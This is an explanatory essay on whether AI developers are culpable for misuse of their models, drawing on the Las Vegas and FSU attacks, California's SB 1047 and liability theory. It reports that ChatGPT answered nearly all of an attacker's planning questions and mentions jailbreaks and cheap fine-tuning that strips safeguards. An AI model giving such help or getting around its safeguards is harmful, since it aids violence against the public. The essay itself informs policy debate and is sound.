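# Are AI developers responsible for misuse? The comparison with operating systems, lab equipment and other general-purpose tools

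## What the argument says

Some people use artificial intelligence (AI) models to commit crimes. They also use operating systems, search engines, telephones and sometimes laboratory equipment, and hardly anyone blames the makers of those tools. People often argue that AI developers (the companies and groups that train models and decide how to release them) therefore deserve no more blame than the makers of ordinary tools. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the comparison holds, and by 2026 the disagreement had reached the courts.

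The question drew wide attention after an explosion in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, drove a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of explosives to the Trump International Hotel and shot himself just before it blew up. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Within about a week, the police announced that Livelsberger had planned the attack partly with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said Livelsberger had looked up how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without giving his name, among other things, as CBS News reported in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack*. McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer".

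OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. The company added that it designs its models to refuse harmful instructions. These statements are slightly in tension. If answers drawn from public information do no harm, OpenAI has little reason to refuse them, and if it has taken on the job of refusing, people can ask how well it does the job. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter tested this by putting the same 22 questions to ChatGPT. It gave detailed answers to all of them except one about which ammunition would be sure to set off the explosive, and the exercise took less than eight minutes.

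Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, asked readers of a *Fortune* newsletter, in effect, how using an AI tool this way differs from searching the web. The experts whom the Review-Journal interviewed disagreed on the answer. Andrew Maynard, who studies technology transitions at Arizona State University, saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, said people could have raised the same worry about public libraries decades ago. But he also noted that with a search engine, Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read documents. The computer scientist Emma Pierson thought a model should clearly refuse these requests.

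### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Operating systems, search engines and laboratory equipment contribute to misuse.
2. The makers of those tools are not culpable for the misuse, that is, they do not deserve blame for it.
3. AI models contribute to misuse in the same way.
4. So AI developers are not culpable for the misuse of their models.

The conclusion follows only if the words "in the same way" cover everything that bears on blame: what the maker knew, what the maker could have done about it, and how closely the help fitted the crime. If they meant only that a model was among the causes of the harm, the conclusion would not follow, because a getaway driver is also among the causes of a robbery, and we blame getaway drivers.

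People often summarize this argument as the claim that AI developers and the makers of ordinary tools are "equally culpable", which can be read in two ways. On the direct reading, AI developers bear no blame because they are like the makers of ordinary tools, who bear none. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quoted, argued along these lines that the creator of a model can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng makes a similar comparison with an electric motor.

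The other reading is a reduction to absurdity. Suppose that AI developers *are* to blame for misuse. Then so is everyone who makes a computer, and since nobody believes that, the supposition must be wrong. Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, built a version of this in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is amended*, against a California bill of 2024 on the safety of the largest AI models. Ball asked readers to imagine that a legislature in 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, had made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm that anyone accomplished with a computer. Computing would be worse today, Ball argued, and even the bill's supporters know it. (Ball did allow that AI might turn out to be nothing like the computer, and that with sufficiently dangerous models a law of this kind would be among the lighter remedies.)

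Logically, the two readings are the same argument run in opposite directions, and both depend on step 2. Knowing that AI developers and computer makers are equally to blame doesn't establish how much blame either carries. Someone who thinks computer makers carry some blame for foreseeable misuse can therefore accept the comparison and reject the conclusion.

### Where it can fail

Critics can challenge the premise about ordinary tools, the claim that AI is like them, or the further step from blame to policy, which the numbered version leaves out.

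Step 2, the premise about ordinary tools, seems plausible for word processors but less so for cars, which both sides cite. In an article on the California bill, Government Technology quoted Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, who pointed out that when a defective car injures someone, the maker is liable and the driver isn't. It also quoted Midha, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who compared the bill to making car manufacturers pay for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. Both can be right about cars. They disagree about whether a misused model is more like a car with a failed seat belt or one that its owner has rebuilt. Step 2 doesn't settle that, because it doesn't distinguish between toolmakers or between kinds of harm.

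A rival comparison likens a chatbot to a human adviser. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had consulted ChatGPT about which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. If a person had been on the other end of the screen, Uthmeier said, prosecutors would be bringing a murder charge. In NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool used by hundreds of millions of people every day". But an operating system doesn't answer questions about when a campus is busy. A chatbot also differs from a human accomplice, who normally knows what the crime is going to be. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Lazzaro a different reason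 to doubt the likeness to general-purpose tools. He said that developers cannot predict what their models will produce, and that the techniques for keeping models safe are still limited and brittle. This unpredictability makes a model less like a calculator, but it also seems to give developers a better excuse for outputs they could not foresee, unless releasing something so unpredictable was itself the mistake.

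Even if the argument shows that AI developers deserve no blame for misuse, it doesn't follow that governments should leave them alone, just as a finding of blame wouldn't prove that a particular liability law was wise. The AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Yet it also concludes that developers should, morally, bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, and that whoever hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

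### Four senses of "responsible"

OpenAI's spokesperson also said of the Florida shooting that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". "Responsible" could mean several different things here. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this ambiguity with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines. The captain was responsible for the ship's safety because that was his job, and he was also responsible for its loss because his drinking caused it. The dispute over AI requires slightly different categories from Hart's, namely causal contribution, culpability, legal liability and a duty to take precautions. Turo, the company through which Livelsberger rented the Cybertruck, can illustrate all four.

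Turo made a *causal contribution* because its service supplied the truck, but that does not by itself make it *culpable*. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and either knew or should have known it was coming. CBS News reported that Livelsberger had no criminal history and that neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police had any prior interest in him. A rental company that checked his record would have found nothing, so it is hard to see what Turo did wrong.

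*Legal liability* means that a court can make someone pay, or punish them. Under the rule of negligence, the defendant pays for harm that resulted from a failure to take reasonable care, so liability roughly matches culpability. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. A legislature could make rental companies such as Turo strictly liable for the harm that customers do with rented vehicles, perhaps so that victims get compensation, without implying that the companies were culpable.

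A *duty to take precautions* concerns what someone ought to do from now on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility, in contrast to retrospective responsibility, which covers blame and punishment. A rental company ought to check licenses and keep track of who has which vehicle before anything goes wrong. The duty can also grow without any past fault. On the same morning as the Las Vegas explosion, a man drove another truck into a crowd in New Orleans, and Fortune (2025) carried a statement from Turo about the renters in both attacks. Two attacks in a day might well be a reason to check the next customer more carefully, even if Turo was blameless in each.

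Distinguishing these senses makes the Florida litigation easier to follow. OpenAI plays down its chatbot's causal contribution by replying that it gave facts available from public sources. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued the company in May 2026. Her complaint centers on a precaution. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that someone would learn when police might need to investigate a planned attack, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (a point about culpability) and had no duty to warn (a point about precautions), according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The parties also dispute whether the constitutional protection of free speech covers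 OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes. That defense could defeat legal liability however much blame the company deserved. In November 2026 California's attorney general added another legal theory, suing OpenAI as a "public nuisance" over what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive safety claims and the development of models that could endanger the public.

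Ball's imaginary law of 1984 would have made manufacturers strictly liable for any major harm. The California bill, on Ball's own account of its amended text, required developers to take "reasonable care" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a duty to take precautions. Ball feared that the bill would have much the same effect as strict liability in practice, and perhaps it would have. But that is a prediction about how courts would apply the bill, and the absurdity of the 1984 law can't establish it.

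### The technology and its terms

A *general-purpose technology* has many uses across many fields, as the electric motor, the computer and the operating system do. A *dual-use* technology can serve both legitimate and harmful ends or, in export control, both civilian and military ones. The terms overlap but are not equivalent. A centrifuge for enriching uranium is dual-use, since it can produce material for a reactor or a bomb, but it is not general-purpose.

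An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Older commercial models were narrow, so one that steered a car could not also diagnose a disease. Developers train a *foundation model* on very broad data, including much of the text on the internet, and people can then put it to many uses. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* counts foundation models "among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised". The most capable foundation models at any given time are called *frontier models*.

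Developers release these models in two main ways. A *hosted model*, such as ChatGPT, runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can see requests and refuse them. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run or alter the model without the developer. *Safeguards* are the developer's measures to make misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask, or limiting who has access. The release method matters to the comparison with operating systems because a developer can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers, much as the maker of an operating system may be unable to see what people do with their copies.

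### Three positions

One position is that the user is to blame for misuse, and that the law should restrict harmful uses rather than the making of general-purpose tools.

Grimmelmann and Widder develop a second view in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*. They argue that a tool's being general-purpose excuses its maker in some circumstances but not in others, so AI developers have to qualify for the excuse case by case.

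The third view is that frontier AI belongs in the same category as controlled dual-use technologies. On this view, developers should guard against misuse and limit who obtains the most dangerous capabilities, whether or not they would deserve blame for what a user did.

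## The case that blame belongs to the user

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the AI entrepreneur and investor Andrew Ng compares AI to electric motors, using a distinction between technologies and applications. For Ng, a technology is a tool that people can apply to many problems, and an application is a product that meets a particular need. A motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng asks readers to imagine a law that made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm. Manufacturers would close or sell only motors too weak to be much use. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also do away with blenders and dialysis machines. Ng thinks governments should regulate applications instead, since they can work out what makes a blender safe and can ban certain munitions altogether.

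Ng added that nobody knows how to make a model, or a motor, that people can't use for harm. People can remove a model's safety training by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on new examples. They can also *jailbreak* a hosted model by wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. If prevention is impossible, it seems unfair to blame developers for failing at it, which leaves the blame with the person who chose to do harm.

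Jeremy Howard, who compared AI models with web browsers and word processors, told the California bill's authors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, another letter from Ng's newsletter, similarly argued that vague requirements could shut out open-source teams that have no revenue to spend on auditors and lawyers. Howard would rather see rules on how people use AI in fields such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. This argument is more about policy than blame.

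### The model as a component

A related argument is that a model is a component, like steel or a software library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs). A steel mill can't tell whether its steel will end up in a bridge or a rifle. The rifle's manufacturer decides how the rifle works, and so should answer for the design. On this view, whoever builds a product around a model, rather than the model's developer, should likewise answer for the product.

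Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, makes a technical version of the argument by separating release from deployment. Releasing a model means handing over its parameters and code, while deploying it means running it as part of a working system. Howard printed the first ten parameters of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, to show that they are just small numbers, which do nothing by themselves. The code that runs them is under 300 lines long and only turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Harm becomes possible once someone connects the output to the world, so Howard would regulate deployment, including deployment inside the developer's own company, but not release. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog." The model inside can do nothing else, however clever it is, because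 the engineer has given it no way to.

The component argument mainly helps developers of open-weight models. Howard writes that "ChatGPT is not a model – it is an application". On that classification, OpenAI makes the finished product as well as the component. It decides what the chatbot should refuse and who can use it, and Howard's proposal would regulate those decisions.

Even for them, the comparison with steel is imperfect. Turning steel into a rifle takes a factory, whereas Howard's own examples show how little work it takes to turn a released model into something quite different. One is Qwen 2, a Chinese model that described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. Fine-tuning it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time produced a version that called Taiwan a sovereign state. Howard complained that the California bill, under a threshold its sponsor had proposed, would have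 made the original developer responsible for the new version. That does seem harsh. But a developer who knows that anyone can remove a model's safeguards in a few hours should assume that someone will when deciding whether to release it.

### What a model can't see

Ng credits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, with the claim that safety is a property of applications. In their AI Snake Oil essay, they argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on what the user does with it, which is information the model doesn't have. The model can therefore refuse the harmful uses only by refusing a great many harmless ones.

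Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest case is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails for a particular target. But the text of the email may be only a reminder about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails of any kind. They made a similar argument about biological weapons in 2024, writing that the information is already online and that the hard part is obtaining the materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology.

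Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They also listed sexual images of adults who hadn't consented, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but added that many developers prevent their models from generating any nudes, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff.

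Even when a model can't tell good uses from bad, its developer may have good reason to make it refuse. The developer has to compare what legitimate users would lose with the harm that refusal would prevent. Legitimate users would lose an enormous amount if models refused to write emails, but they might lose little if models refused to explain how to make a particular virus more contagious, because few people need those instructions. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to the essay, likewise argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

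### Defenses downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a powerful technology of a familiar kind. They argue that the main defenses against misuse have to be downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker tries to use its output. For phishing, those defenses are email filters, browser protections against malicious sites and security training, which can work whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, they are controls on buying the necessary materials and equipment.

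Narayanan and Kapoor object to the solution of showing the model more context, because it would require extensive access to users' personal information and give thieves a new target. They also worry that refusals would hinder defenders. Google has used language models to improve its automated testing of open-source software for security flaws. A model that refused to look for flaws would be useless for this work, while determined attackers could train their own models.

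They don't conclude that developers should do nothing. "We are not against model alignment," they write, meaning here the training that makes models refuse misuse. They think it hinders casual wrongdoers, but they object to making it the main defense.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, such as preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Part of its argument is that restrictions on what companies can release burden the makers of tools instead of the people who misuse them, and can also deprive everyone else of the tools. It gives the example of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime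 to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that became law applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also more worried in the 2026 essay than in its predecessor. In 2025 they held that advances in automated bug-finding tend to favor defenders. A year later they wrote that AI might upset the balance between attack and defense, as computer worms once did, and that hospitals, schools and power grids would be at real risk. They accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor called the project important but insufficient. They argued that such restrictions gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are not far behind, and that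 the priority should be to prepare for the time when everyone has the same capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse doesn't depend on their better-known prediction that AI will change the economy slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that prediction, among others. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how quickly the defenders can prepare.

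### The dispute over SB 1047

The argument had its biggest political test in 2024, when California considered Senate Bill 1047, the bill that Ball, Ng and Howard all attacked. In the version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It concerned only "critical harms":

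- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other harms of comparable severity.

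The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The Las Vegas explosion would have been far outside its scope, because the injuries were minor and, if OpenAI was right, because the information was public.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation led to harm or imminent danger, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30 percent for later violations.

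Opponents objected both to the bill's principle and to what they thought it required. On the principle, *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* took the position that blame belongs to the user. It argued that the bill punished AI research instead of bad actors, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who said the bill would hurt open-source development "by applying liability to downstream use".

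Many critics of California's AI safety bill described requirements much stricter than those in its text. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collected examples. Researchers at Caltech said it was virtually impossible to meet the standard of safety they thought the bill imposed. But the draft at the time required "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The draft did make it perjury to lie in a safety document, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake wouldn't count. Later amendments removed the perjury provision. Others said that the bill would burden startups and academics, few of whom spend $100 million on training a model.

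Some of the criticism was justified. The bill originally set its threshold by computing power alone, so some early fears about small companies had more basis than they did by August, when the bill also had a $100 million minimum. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that developers of open-weight models could never comply with the requirement to be able to shut a model down. The wording was ambiguous when Li wrote, and it remained so until the final amendments made clear that the requirement applied only to models the developer still controlled.

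The critics also had a good point about fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis that otherwise called the bill's requirements "not onerous", gave it some support. Under the June draft, a developer remained responsible for a model that others had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original training's computing power. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much alteration. The final bill softened the duty to reasonable care but kept the computing threshold.

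Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) partly agreed with Ng. He objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. But he also objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, which is a reason to cover more developers. He rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, called for safety protocols and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". So he was rejecting this particular bill more than endorsing the view that developers owe nothing. California's next attempt, in 2025, kept a similar exclusion for public information, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

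The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Newsom had it backwards. His *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* describes the alternative to safe development as rules about what people may do with a dangerous system, "with no way to enforce that on users". Howard would reply that theft, election interference and making illegal drugs are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. That is true, but the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who, like Livelsberger, doesn't expect to survive.

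### What the motor comparison leaves open

Ng's imaginary law makes manufacturers pay for every harmful use of a motor, however careful they were. SB 1047 was much narrower. A closer comparison would be a law that required the makers of extremely expensive motors to check whether their motors would materially help someone to cause mass casualties, and to take reasonable care if so. Nearly every manufacturer would do the check, find nothing and carry on. The law might be a waste of time, but we would still have blenders. The motor comparison is a good reason to reject liability for every misuse. It's not a reason to think that developers owe no precautions. (Ramakrishnan, writing about tort law, rejects Ng's view as well.)

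In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Gary Marcus answered Ng with the example of explosives, a different dual-use technology. Governments let companies make and sell explosives, but set rules about how they make them, whom they sell them to and what they have to report.

The user's guilt also does little to settle whether anyone else is to blame, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. If a shopkeeper sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he plans to stab, the shopkeeper is at fault, and the man is no less guilty of murder.

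People who hold this position can answer that a precaution is worth demanding only if it helps, and that most precautions inside the model don't. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the *least cost avoider* principle, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For a phishing email, that may well be the company that filters the victim's mail. But the principle also supports their call for monitoring standards for hosts, since they think misuse is much easier to spot afterward than to prevent inside the model. On their view, the user is chiefly to blame, but the host should still monitor for misuse.

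Howard answers that nobody can show an open-weight model will stay safe after strangers have altered it, so a duty to show this before release amounts to a ban on release. The best models would then all be closed products of large companies, and outside researchers would lose the access to parameters they need to study them. Brookings partly conceded the point. People could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was unreasonable.

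I think this argument succeeds against a demand for proof of safety, but not against a duty of reasonable care. Under that duty, a developer could still release a model that would be little help in killing large numbers of people, even though anyone could fine-tune it. The duty would block a release only if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Howard would then have to argue that the benefits of openness justified the risk, and it wouldn't be enough to say that the parameters are just numbers.

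Critics also dispute who should pay for the harm. Marcus accused Ng of being happy to let society pay, even for half a billion dollars of damage. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued that SB 1047 asked too little, and that strict liability would merely make developers pay for the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with these critics. They acknowledge that downstream defenses impose a great cost on everyone else, and they think developers are morally obliged to bear some of it, but they see no legal way to make developers pay.

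Downstream defenses also take time to build. Email filters have had a couple of decades to become fairly good, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their 2026 essay that governments have done little so far to prepare for attacks that use AI. If a developer knows that hospitals don't yet have better security, saying that they ought to is a weak excuse for releasing a model with new hacking abilities today instead of in six months.

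## The case that being general-purpose excuses a maker only sometimes

Grimmelmann and Widder ask why the good uses of a technology should override its harmful ones. We don't usually excuse a harm because of unrelated good. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still to blame for killing one by operating drunk. If a developer could and should have prevented a harm, it isn't obvious why the essays and spreadsheets other people produced with the same model should count in the developer's favor.

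According to the abstract of one paper, six factors explain when the appeal to a technology's generality is persuasive, but the abstract doesn't name them. Other writers give their own accounts of when the excuse works.

Generality might matter because it makes misuse hard to prevent without also blocking legitimate uses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued with the example of emails. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar point by contrasting computers and generative AI with a toaster, which can't be used to design a bioweapon but has few uses besides making toast.

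If this is right, the strength of the excuse depends on how much legitimate use a precaution would prevent. The maker of an operating system has a strong excuse for not blocking every malicious program, because a program that encrypts files for ransom does much the same thing as one that encrypts them for privacy. The maker of a uranium centrifuge has a weaker excuse, since it has few buyers and can investigate them and turn away suspicious ones with little harm to the rest. An AI model can resemble either product, depending on whether someone asks it to write an email or to help make a virus more contagious. So the same developer could have a good excuse for one misuse of a model and no excuse for another.

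### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Narayanan and Kapoor used the least cost avoider principle to argue mainly for defenses downstream of the model. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth used the same principle to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023). He was answering a commenter who wrote that making cars, ladders or knives robust to misuse "is not the manufacturer's job".

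Wentworth begins with a story about a bomber whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. Everyone blamed the pilots, but the solution was to put a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argues that when a product has enough users, some will make whatever mistakes the design allows, and some will misuse it on purpose. Telling each of them to behave won't stop this, so only the designer can do much to reduce the total number of mistakes and misuses.

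But not every harm is worth preventing. Wentworth's next example is a steam railroad whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. Banning trains would stop the fires, but the trains may be worth far more than the crops. If the railroad has to pay for the fires instead, it will keep running as long as it earns enough to cover them. The cheapest solution may be for the farmer to plant clover, which is less flammable. According to Coase's theorem in economics, if bargaining cost nothing, either of them could be liable without affecting efficiency, because a liable railroad could pay the farmer to plant clover. Real bargaining is expensive, so Wentworth would usually put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For misuse of a widely available product, he thinks that is the manufacturer.

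The commenter had compared this to making Adobe liable for teenagers who use Photoshop to fake driver's licenses, and predicted that all legal graphics software would be terrible forever. Wentworth accepts the comparison but not the prediction. He expects that Photoshop would cost slightly more and include code that tries to recognize a license. AI companies would likewise shut out their worst users and make their models harder to jailbreak, or pay for the harm and raise their prices. Ball's reduction to absurdity, based on the 1984 Macintosh, assumed that nobody would want computer makers to pay for misuse, but Wentworth's principles suggest that those makers should pay.

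Wentworth's main historical evidence is workers' compensation. Factory workers once bore most of the cost of their injuries. After the law made employers pay a fixed amount for each injury, whoever was at fault, employers installed safety devices and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell. But a critic of Wentworth's post pointed out that the system has an exception for willful misconduct.

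The exception makes economic sense because redesigning a lever once saves every pilot the effort of constant vigilance. The rubber wheel works because no pilot is trying to get around it. Refraining from a crime, however, takes no effort, and a designer who wants to stop criminals faces opponents who can study the finished design and adapt to it.

Another objection is that the cheapest preventer will often be the victim. Keeping an heirloom in a vault is cheaper than making a backpack that can't carry stolen heirlooms. If the backpack's maker were liable, the maker of the thief's shoes might be too. Often both the maker and the victim could help prevent the harm. The critic therefore preferred to list reasonable precautions for a manufacturer and make it liable only if it had skipped a relevant one, a standard close to negligence. Wentworth worries about such lists because of what happens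 in medicine, where doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. If doctors were liable for the harm itself, only precautions that prevented harm would save them money.

Wentworth revised the proposal in reply to the point about malice. The victim could still recover damages from the seller, but the seller could then sue whoever caused the harm on purpose, so a wrongdoer who can pay ends up paying. The rule makes the most difference when a user can do more damage than they could pay for, as a mass shooter can. A gun seller who had to cover the rest would have a reason to learn about customers and buy insurance. A critic agreed that somebody should be second in line to pay, after the culprit, but saw no reason why it should be the manufacturer by default.

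### Boeing and September 11

One commenter asked whether the proposal implied that the September 11 attacks should have bankrupted Boeing, which made all four hijacked planes. Someone replied that it didn't, because Boeing would have owed about half a billion dollars. The attacks killed about 3,000 people, and the replier assumed $150,000 for each death, which they took to be a typical life insurance payout.

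But life insurance payouts are a poor measure of what a death costs, and courts often award much more. US road safety regulators value a statistical life at about $12.5 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a safety measure. At that figure, 3,000 deaths come to $37.5 billion, roughly Boeing's market value in 2001. This leaves out thousands of injuries and billions of dollars of property damage. So if a court had suddenly imposed full liability, Boeing probably would have gone bankrupt.

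Defenders of the proposal answered that if the rule had always been in force, Boeing would have charged more for planes and bought insurance, and that air travel is worth far more than the attacks cost. This seems plausible. If an attack on that scale happened once every 50 years, $37.5 billion would average $750 million a year. Airlines carried more than 1.5 billion passengers in 2001, so the cost would have been at most about 50 cents per passenger, provided someone was willing to insure the risk.

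It's less clear what the payments would have achieved. Boeing sold its planes to airlines, so vetting its customers wouldn't have stopped the hijackers. Stronger cockpit doors might have, and regulators required them after the attacks. A manufacturer that expected to pay for hijackings might have fitted them sooner, but airlines and airports could have taken precautions too. Nothing in the example suggests that Boeing deserved blame. Wentworth's argument is about which rule gives companies the best incentives, and such a rule can make a blameless company pay.

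### The coding tutor and the email tool

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks strict liability for every misuse would be a mistake. He writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability, meaning liability for wrongs over which the victim can sue, that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Many legal scholars want to replace it with something stricter, and his 2026 article is a qualified defense of keeping it.

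Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into databases and uses the skill to steal someone's cryptocurrency. He also imagines a tool that makes sending emails so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. In both cases the model contributed to the crime. But he finds it highly implausible that the developer should have to pay merely because it released the model, and he expects that virtually every court would agree.

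The same problem arises when somebody else alters the model. Suppose a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model, the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that the developer should be liable unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless.

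His main reason is that a developer can't charge for all the good its model does. Suppose the coding tutor produces benefits worth $100 million for its pupils and everyone they go on to work for, and the developer keeps $20 million of that as profit. Suppose also that a few pupils do $30 million of damage. The tutor is worth having, since the benefits exceed the damage by $70 million. But if the developer has to pay for all the damage, it loses $10 million and withdraws the tutor. In economists' terms, strict liability makes the developer *internalize* all the costs of its activity while it internalizes only some of the benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters especially for foundation models, because a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who never pay for it. He adds that such a model can be misused in so many ways that misuse is difficult to foresee or insure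 against.

This is one answer to Grimmelmann and Widder. A rule that ignores a tool's good uses may do more harm than it prevents, even though those uses don't cancel the harmful ones.

Ramakrishnan quotes an old reply to this from an English case of 1880, that the public is better off without a dangerous machine if its profits won't pay for the damage it does. He answers that liability has probably driven some very beneficial products, such as vaccines, off the market or reduced their supply. Liability would also change what developers allow their models to do. For example, a model might answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the model refuse far too often. Having to pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified would bring the developer's interests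 closer to everyone else's.

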